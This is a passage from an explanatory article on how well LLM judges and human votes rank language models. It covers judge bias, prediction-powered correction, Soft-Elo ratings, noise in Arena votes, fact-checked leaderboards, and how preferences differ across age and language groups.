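The more important limitation is that Kohli measured individual verdicts, not rankings of systems. How much averaging several judges improves a ranking depends on how strongly their system-specific biases are correlated. In the earlier model with biases of 3 points, a single judge reversed a true 2-point gap 32% of the time. Averaging nine judges with independent biases would reduce this to 8%. If their biases had a correlation of 0.39, like the errors in Kohli's data, averaging would reduce it only to 24%.

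Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, tested how well a panel of eight judges could rank 55 models, using 18,158 Arena comparisons. The judges' individual rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.936 with the human ranking, and their combined votes reached 0.958. The best single judge reached 0.976, though on a larger set of comparisons. Pooling therefore improved on a typical judge but probably not on the best one. Finding the best judge requires human labels, so a panel is still a sensible choice for a developer who has none. It reduces the risk from one judge's peculiarities but can still misrank systems that the judges jointly favour.

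### An accurate judge that ranks systems backwards

A developer who relies on the most accurate judge instead of pooling several can still get the ranking wrong. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show how an accurate judge can reverse a ranking when the systems are better than the judge.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and a developer uses its answers as the answer key. System A gets the same 80 questions right plus 15 more, and system B gets them right plus 5 more, so their true scores are 95 and 85. On the 20 questions that the judge gets wrong, a correct answer counts as a mistake and a wrong answer counts as correct. A gets 5 of these questions wrong and B gets 15 wrong, so A scores 85 and B scores 95.

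Real tests have more than two possible answers, and better systems miss some questions that the judge gets right, so the reversal is usually less complete. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's answers to mark Claude Sonnet on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, along with hypothetical versions of Claude with some of its wrong answers corrected. GPT-4 was right 84% of the time, but the ranking was badly distorted. Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy, also scrambled the order of ten real leading models.

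In these examples the judge has to answer the questions itself. A judge that only has to recognise a good answer, or that can run a program to check it, may accurately evaluate even systems that outperform it. The examples apply most directly to difficult questions where the judge cannot spot errors it would also make.

Without further assumptions, high agreement with people does not prevent this problem. If the judge agrees with people on a share r of each system's outputs, its average score for any one system can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. In the worst case, all the judge's errors help one system and hurt the other, so a ranking is certain only when the gap is more than 2(1 − r). At 85% agreement that is 30 points, and guaranteeing the ranking for a 2-point gap would require agreement above 99%.

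### Correcting each system with human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* removes the judge's bias by measuring it separately for each system. The judge marks a large number of a system's outputs, and people mark a small random sample that the judge marks too. The estimate of the system's quality is

judge's average on the large set + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the small set

In the earlier example of a system that fails persuasively, people's marks would show that the judge overrates A by about 2 points and B by about 14. Subtracting these errors from the judge's scores of 72% and 74% puts A ahead again. The analyst can make this correction without knowing why the judge favours B.

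With enough human marks, the method puts all systems that have their own marked samples in the order the same people would have produced by marking everything, whatever the judge's biases. It doesn't guarantee this for a system without a marked sample because, as Fiedler warns, a correction that suits one model may not suit another.

The idea also works for votes. *AutoEval Done Right*, which is unrelated to Arena's AutoEval service, applies it to Arena's pairwise comparisons, and its estimates are more accurate than those from the human votes alone.

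For agents that talk to a simulated user, human labels on the transcripts would correct only the judge's errors, not the bias that the simulated user introduces. To correct that bias as well, the small sample would have to consist of conversations with real users.

### How many human labels a judge can save

The judge's verdicts make each human mark go further, but not by much. Dorner and colleagues prove that they can multiply the value of the human marks by at most

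1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and people's on that system's outputs. This limit applies to every unbiased method that uses random samples and pass/fail marks, even if the judge marks an unlimited number of outputs.

For the two systems above, 200 human marks combined with the judge's marks would be as informative as at most about 320 human marks alone for A and 250 for B. The judge helps less with B, the system it misjudges more.

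Their main theorem shows that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge marks a system's outputs correctly at least half the time, but no more often than the system succeeds. The judge can therefore at most double the effective number of human marks. Such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system does, so many of the outputs it marks as failures are actually correct.

Confirming a gap between 80% and 78% would take nearly 3,200 human marks per system. Using a judge that is right no more than 78% of the time could reduce that to about 1,600 at best.

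A better judge can save more. If it makes half as many mistakes as the system it judges, the limit rises from two to four. This can happen when checking an answer is easier than producing it, or when a strong model judges a weak one. In tests on MMLU and MT-bench, however, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model.

The theorem does not cover close contests on a leaderboard, because a system's win rate of about 50% is lower than a useful judge's accuracy. The general formula still applies. If the judge agrees with 80% of human votes, whether the system won or lost, ρ is 0.6 and 100 votes are worth at most 156. To double the votes' value, the judge would have to agree with more than 85% of them. People agree with one another only about 80% of the time, so part of this limit comes from differences in human taste rather than the judge's faults.

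The method of correction also matters. An older approach estimates the judge's error rates and solves the pass/fail formula for the true success rate. This requires dividing by Youden's J, which greatly magnifies any error when J is small. In simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, with a judge that was right 60% of the time, this approach produced intervals about ten times as wide as those of PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference that gives an unreliable judge less weight. The judge's uncorrected average produced narrow intervals that often missed the true value.

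### Ratings for models that people have not judged

Kargi and Salinas's method, Soft-Elo, needs no human labels for the new model, but it does need votes on other models. A judge scores two responses on six criteria from 1 to 10. The usual procedure would record only which response won. Soft-Elo instead converts the difference in average scores, s, into the probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one:

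1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

The researchers use human votes on the other models to estimate β, which determines how a score lead converts into a chance of winning. With β = 0.5, a half-point lead becomes a 56% chance and a four-point lead becomes 88%. They then fit a Bradley-Terry model to these probabilities.

Kargi and Salinas tested this on 55 Arena models, leaving out each model's human votes in turn. The average error in a model's rating across eight judges fell from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points. The order hardly changed, and no judge's Spearman correlation moved by more than 0.012.

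This is because the judges had mostly exaggerated the distances between models, rating strong models too high and weak ones too low. Shrinking the scale corrects that without changing the models' order. A simpler version that treated every win as a 75% chance had an error of 17.5 points, although the researchers chose that percentage after seeing the results. Much of the benefit therefore comes from shrinking the scale, not from knowing how clearly each response won. Soft-Elo helps estimate how far apart two models are, but it does not remove a judge's preference for one of them. Kargi and Salinas note that judges still favour models from their own family.

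On a French-language dataset, the method made the ranking worse for two of the judges. The Spearman correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.66 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.81 to 0.58 for Qwen3-32B, because their score differences barely predicted which response people would prefer. Swapping the positions of the responses, a check that needs no human labels, would have revealed a problem with Qwen3-32B, which changed its verdict in 47% of comparisons. Qwen3.5-27B was more consistent, so only human votes could reveal that its score differences were poor predictors.

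Soft-Elo also gives each new model an interval for its human rating. It measures how far the judge's rating was from the human rating for models that have both, then makes the interval wide enough to have covered 90% of those errors. This technique, *conformal prediction*, guarantees that intervals for new models will contain the human rating at least 90% of the time on average, provided the new models resemble those used for calibration.

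The guarantee covers each model's rating, not the order of two models. For the best judges, the intervals were typically about 75 points wide, so two intervals stop overlapping only when the ratings are about 75 points apart. At that gap, voters would prefer the better model 61% of the time. The gaps at the top of Arena's ranking are much too small for this method to determine the order of those models.

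The intervals also became unreliable when Kargi and Salinas applied the original calibration to a newer Arena dataset, where only 71% of them contained the human rating. Recalibrating on that dataset raised the figure to 94%, but required human ratings for some of its models. In the main experiment, the researchers calibrated the intervals on 27 models with human ratings, and few companies have user ratings for that many of their own systems.

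## Which human ranking should count as correct?

Whether an evaluator ranks systems correctly depends on the reference ranking, and the studies so far have used very different references. Thakur and colleagues had people mark trivia answers right or wrong, and the markers almost always agreed. Han and Kim used votes from anonymous visitors who picked the response they preferred. GAUGE used a program that checked whether an agent had completed its task. The trivia study supports the view that bias cancels out, while the voting study supports the view that it can reverse the order. Some of this disagreement may come from the references rather than the evaluators, since the same judge could agree well with right-or-wrong marks and poorly with preference votes.

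### Votes are a noisy reference

Suppose people prefer system A to system B in 53% of comparisons, which is roughly what the 18-point gap at the top of Arena's October ranking implied. A perfect evaluator would rank A first. But if only 101 people vote, B wins the vote about 27% of the time, and the perfect evaluator then appears wrong.

The table extends the example to a whole ranking, under the assumptions that a third of the pairs are this close, that the votes on each pair decide its order, and that the votes order all the other pairs correctly.

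| Votes per pair | Chance that B wins the vote | Average tau of a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 27% | 0.82 |
| 401 | 11% | 0.92 |
| 1,001 | 3% | 0.98 |

With about 100 votes per pair, a perfect evaluator would only just pass Han and Kim's registered threshold of 0.8. They had slightly more votes per pair, and their Bradley-Terry model pooled votes across pairs, which reduces noise. Two of their judges also reached 0.89 against the same votes, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the others' lower scores.

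Some researchers leave out pairs of systems when the human votes don't clearly favor either one. This avoids penalizing the evaluator for noise in the votes, but it also removes many near-equal pairs, which are the hardest to rank. The resulting tau is therefore weak evidence of how well the evaluator would rank two similar systems.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured how few votes can decide first place. The method estimates how much each vote contributes to one model's lead over another, removes the most influential votes, and refits the Bradley-Terry model to confirm that the order has changed. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two votes (0.003%) was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another in first place. In those two votes, the second-place version had lost to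 models ranked 43rd and 45th. A loss to a much weaker model lowers a strong model's score much more than a loss to a close rival.

Arena also reports ranks based on confidence intervals, under which several models can share first place. Changing which models ranked first took 29 votes. On MT-bench, where experts had voted on carefully chosen questions, changing the top model took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Using an LLM judge instead of people did not make first place consistently more or less secure.

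These figures describe the worst case, because Huang and colleagues chose the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. When they removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. The result therefore shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, not that the whole ranking was fragile. But an evaluator that put the other version first would have been counted as wrong about the winner because of two votes.

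### Preference and correctness

Even with unlimited votes, people may prefer a response that contains mistakes. In GAUGE, readers' satisfaction with a conversation did not show whether the agent had completed the task. A developer who cares about correctness may therefore want to compare an evaluator's ranking with one based on accuracy instead of human preference.

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, did this with five benchmarks that have answer keys. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers. A judge then saw pairs of answers, without the key, and chose the one it was more confident was correct. A Bradley-Terry model turned these choices into a ranking, which the researchers compared with the models' accuracy. They also had the judge mark answers one at a time. These are the results for their main judge, gpt-oss-20b,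 a small open-weight model from OpenAI:

| Benchmark | Models | Pairs of models reversed | Tau, comparing answers | Tau, marking single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 12 | 6% | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 10 | 8.9% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 | 7.4% | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 13 | 7.7% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11 | about 20% | 0.56 | 0.24 |

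Comparing answers gave an average tau of 0.79. Marking single answers worked slightly better than comparing them on four of the five benchmarks. Comparing worked better only on SimpleQA, where the judge, gpt-oss-20b, could answer just 4.9% of the questions correctly. The judge still put about four in five pairs of models in the right order.

Weak models also tend to write worse-looking answers, which is part of the explanation. In about 58% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so they could not be separated by correctness. A ranking based only on those comparisons still had a tau of 0.68. One cue was *echo*, Remeli and Hardt's term for a model repeating itself after giving its final answer. They added echo to answers from BIG-Bench Hard and used o3 as the judge. The judge had originally preferred the first answer in 65% of pairs. This fell to 29% when the first answer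 contained echo and rose to 81% when the second did. When exactly one answer was correct, echo had no clear effect.

A bias against echo helps the ranking here because less accurate models echo more. Echo appeared in 98% of answers from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B and in none of GPT-4o's. The bias would not help separate leading models that all stop when they have finished. The study covered a wide range of models, and the researchers removed models within one percentage point of each other in accuracy. Restoring the close models on GSM8K lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82, but the full set still included many weak models. The judge was also asked about correctness, so the study does not show how well accuracy would match a ranking based on general preference, or on open-ended requests.

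Even an accuracy ranking depends on a choice about what to count. Remeli and Hardt measured accuracy on SimpleQA only over the questions that a model attempted, so declining to answer didn't lower a model's score. When Phi-4 graded answers one at a time, it labelled 77% of these non-answers incorrect. This lowered the scores of the Claude models, which often declined to answer, and Phi-4's ranking had a tau of −0.48 with the accuracy ranking. A developer who considers a non-answer a failure would use a different accuracy ranking, and Phi-4's ranking might agree with it much more closely.

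### Adding factual accuracy to Arena's votes

Arena introduced an optional leaderboard on July 14, 2026 that combines votes with fact-checking. Arena samples its battles at random and extracts the claims in each response that can be checked on the web. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The response whose claims have the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a larger difference counts as a stronger win. A response with no checkable claims never loses, and it beats one whose claims are mostly false.

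A single Bradley-Terry model then fits both the votes and the factual results, with a default weight of 25% on the factual results. Suppose that one model leads another by 12 points on votes but trails by 60 on factual accuracy. If the combined score were a simple weighted average, the first model would trail by 6 points at the default weight:

0.75 × 12 − 0.25 × 60 = −6

The two models would tie at a weight of about 17%. Their order depends on how much someone values accuracy, which neither the votes nor the fact-checks can determine.

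Arena checked more than 2 million claims, and about 87% of those in its main text leaderboard were true. As the weight on factual accuracy increased, scores for GPT and Grok models rose or stayed level, while scores for Claude and Gemini fell or stayed level. Scores for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Across models, preference correlated positively but weakly with factual accuracy.

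An LLM judge that detects false claims could therefore agree less with Arena's standard ranking for a good reason. But the factual ranking is also an imperfect reference. Because it averages over claims, nine trivial true claims can offset one dangerous false one. The search agents are also language models, and if they and a judge rely on the same unreliable website, they will accept the same false claim.

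### Whose preferences the average represents

A single ranking also has to combine people who want different things. Suppose that 60% of users belong to a group that prefers A to B in 60% of comparisons, and the other 40% belong to a group that prefers A in only 30%. Overall, A wins

0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 48%

of comparisons, so B ranks first even though the larger group prefers A. If the first group grew to 70% of users, A would win 51% and take the lead. An evaluator that perfectly predicted the first group's choices would be wrong about the first audience and right about the second.

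In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) measured how much real rankings differ between groups. They work at Prolific, which recruits research participants. Their 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain each talked to two anonymous models at once, on a topic of their choice, and picked a winner. The researchers ranked 28 models overall and within groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics.

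A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Some of these shifts must be due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the groups were similar in size, so chance should have affected all three comparisons about equally. The larger shifts by age therefore probably reflect real differences in taste.

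Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and was particularly popular with older people, but it ranked only 13th on HELM, a collection of automated benchmarks. The two ranks aren't directly comparable because HELM covers a different set of models, but a gap that large suggests the methods measure different qualities.

People's rankings of models may differ even more by language than by age. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) split about 89,000 Arena votes by the language of the request. When they ranked the 52 models separately for each language family, each of the overall top five moved by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok 4 came last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. These shifts are probably exaggerated, because they included groups with as few as 50 votes, or about two appearances per model.

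Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, looked at pairs of models instead. They drew two language groups at random, with larger groups more likely to be drawn, and checked whether both preferred the same model. For the five most disputed pairs, the groups disagreed in 42% to 47% of draws, close to the 50% expected if each group had chosen at random. For example, voters overall preferred Claude Opus 4 with thinking to Gemini 2.0 Flash, but several non-English groups preferred Gemini. Most pairs will show less disagreement than these five.

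One response is to give up on a single ranking. Khalaf and colleagues choose a mix of models that does as well as possible for the least satisfied group. On the Arena data, the ordinary version of their method chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the version that protects every language group chose a mix of four models. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, keep a leaderboard but require its top places to satisfy *local stability*. Roughly, no sizeable group of users should all prefer the same lower-ranked model to every model at the top. They found that the standard Bradley-Terry ranking can violate this condition on Arena's data.

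Some preferences seem to vary little between groups. *HumT DumT* (2025) found no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models in how much people liked a human-like tone. This was only one trait, but it suggests that some evaluator biases would matter about equally to everyone.

These studies compared people with other people, so they do not show which groups an evaluator represents best. Han and Kim did check their judges separately on English and non-English comparisons. The judges' taus ranged from 0.11 to 0.94 in English and from 0.17 to 0.89 in other languages, so the choice of judge mattered far more than whether the comparisons were in English. The data did not identify voters by age or country.

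### Agreement when people are biased too

The gap identity can include people's biases as well as the evaluator's. If "real gap" means the difference in whatever quality the developer cares about, such as correctness, then

people's gap = real gap + difference in people's biases

evaluator's gap = real gap + difference in evaluator's biases

Subtracting one line from the other removes the real gap, so how closely the evaluator matches people depends only on how similar their biases are, not on whether either is right.

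In the example below, people and one evaluator put B ahead of A by 2 points, while a second evaluator puts A ahead by 4. Two quite different situations produce these results. A positive number means that A leads.

| Situation | Real gap | People | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and evaluator 1 overrate B by 6 | +4 | −2 | −2 | +4 |
| Evaluator 2 overrates A by 6 | −2 | −2 | −2 | +4 |

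Evaluator 1 agrees perfectly with people in both situations, and Evaluator 2 disagrees with them in both. But in the first situation people are wrong, so Evaluator 1 repeats their mistake and only Evaluator 2 is right. More votes or verdicts would confirm the same gaps without showing which situation is real.

Evidence suggests that people have biases of this kind. Petrova and colleagues cite a study by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, who found that people give too little weight to factual errors in their ratings and that an assertive tone influences those ratings. They also cite work by Junlong Li and colleagues, in which people were less sensitive to errors than advanced language models and cared more about whether a response shared their opinion. A judge that shares these biases will agree with voters more closely than one that doesn't.

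So the two larger Claude judges may have been better judges of quality, even though they agreed less with Arena's voters than Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did. Han and Kim say only that Haiku's and Flash-Lite's preferences were closer to the voters', not that their verdicts were more correct. But the larger judges could just as well have preferences that neither voters nor experts share. Their preference for Anthropic's models is consistent with that explanation, but also with those models giving better answers.

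Unanimity among judges does not establish which ranking is correct. In the Arena analysis that Han and Kim cite, twelve judges compared responses from 1,460 battles. Even when all twelve chose the same response, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. The voters may have missed errors, the judges may share a bias, or people may want different things from the same request.

The Arena voters' ranking is correct by definition for some purposes, such as predicting a company's next model's place on Arena. An evaluator used for this needs to share the voters' tastes, including their mistakes. But a company that builds a medical assistant needs an evaluator that notices a wrong dose even when patients like the answer, and high agreement with Arena would be poor evidence that it does.
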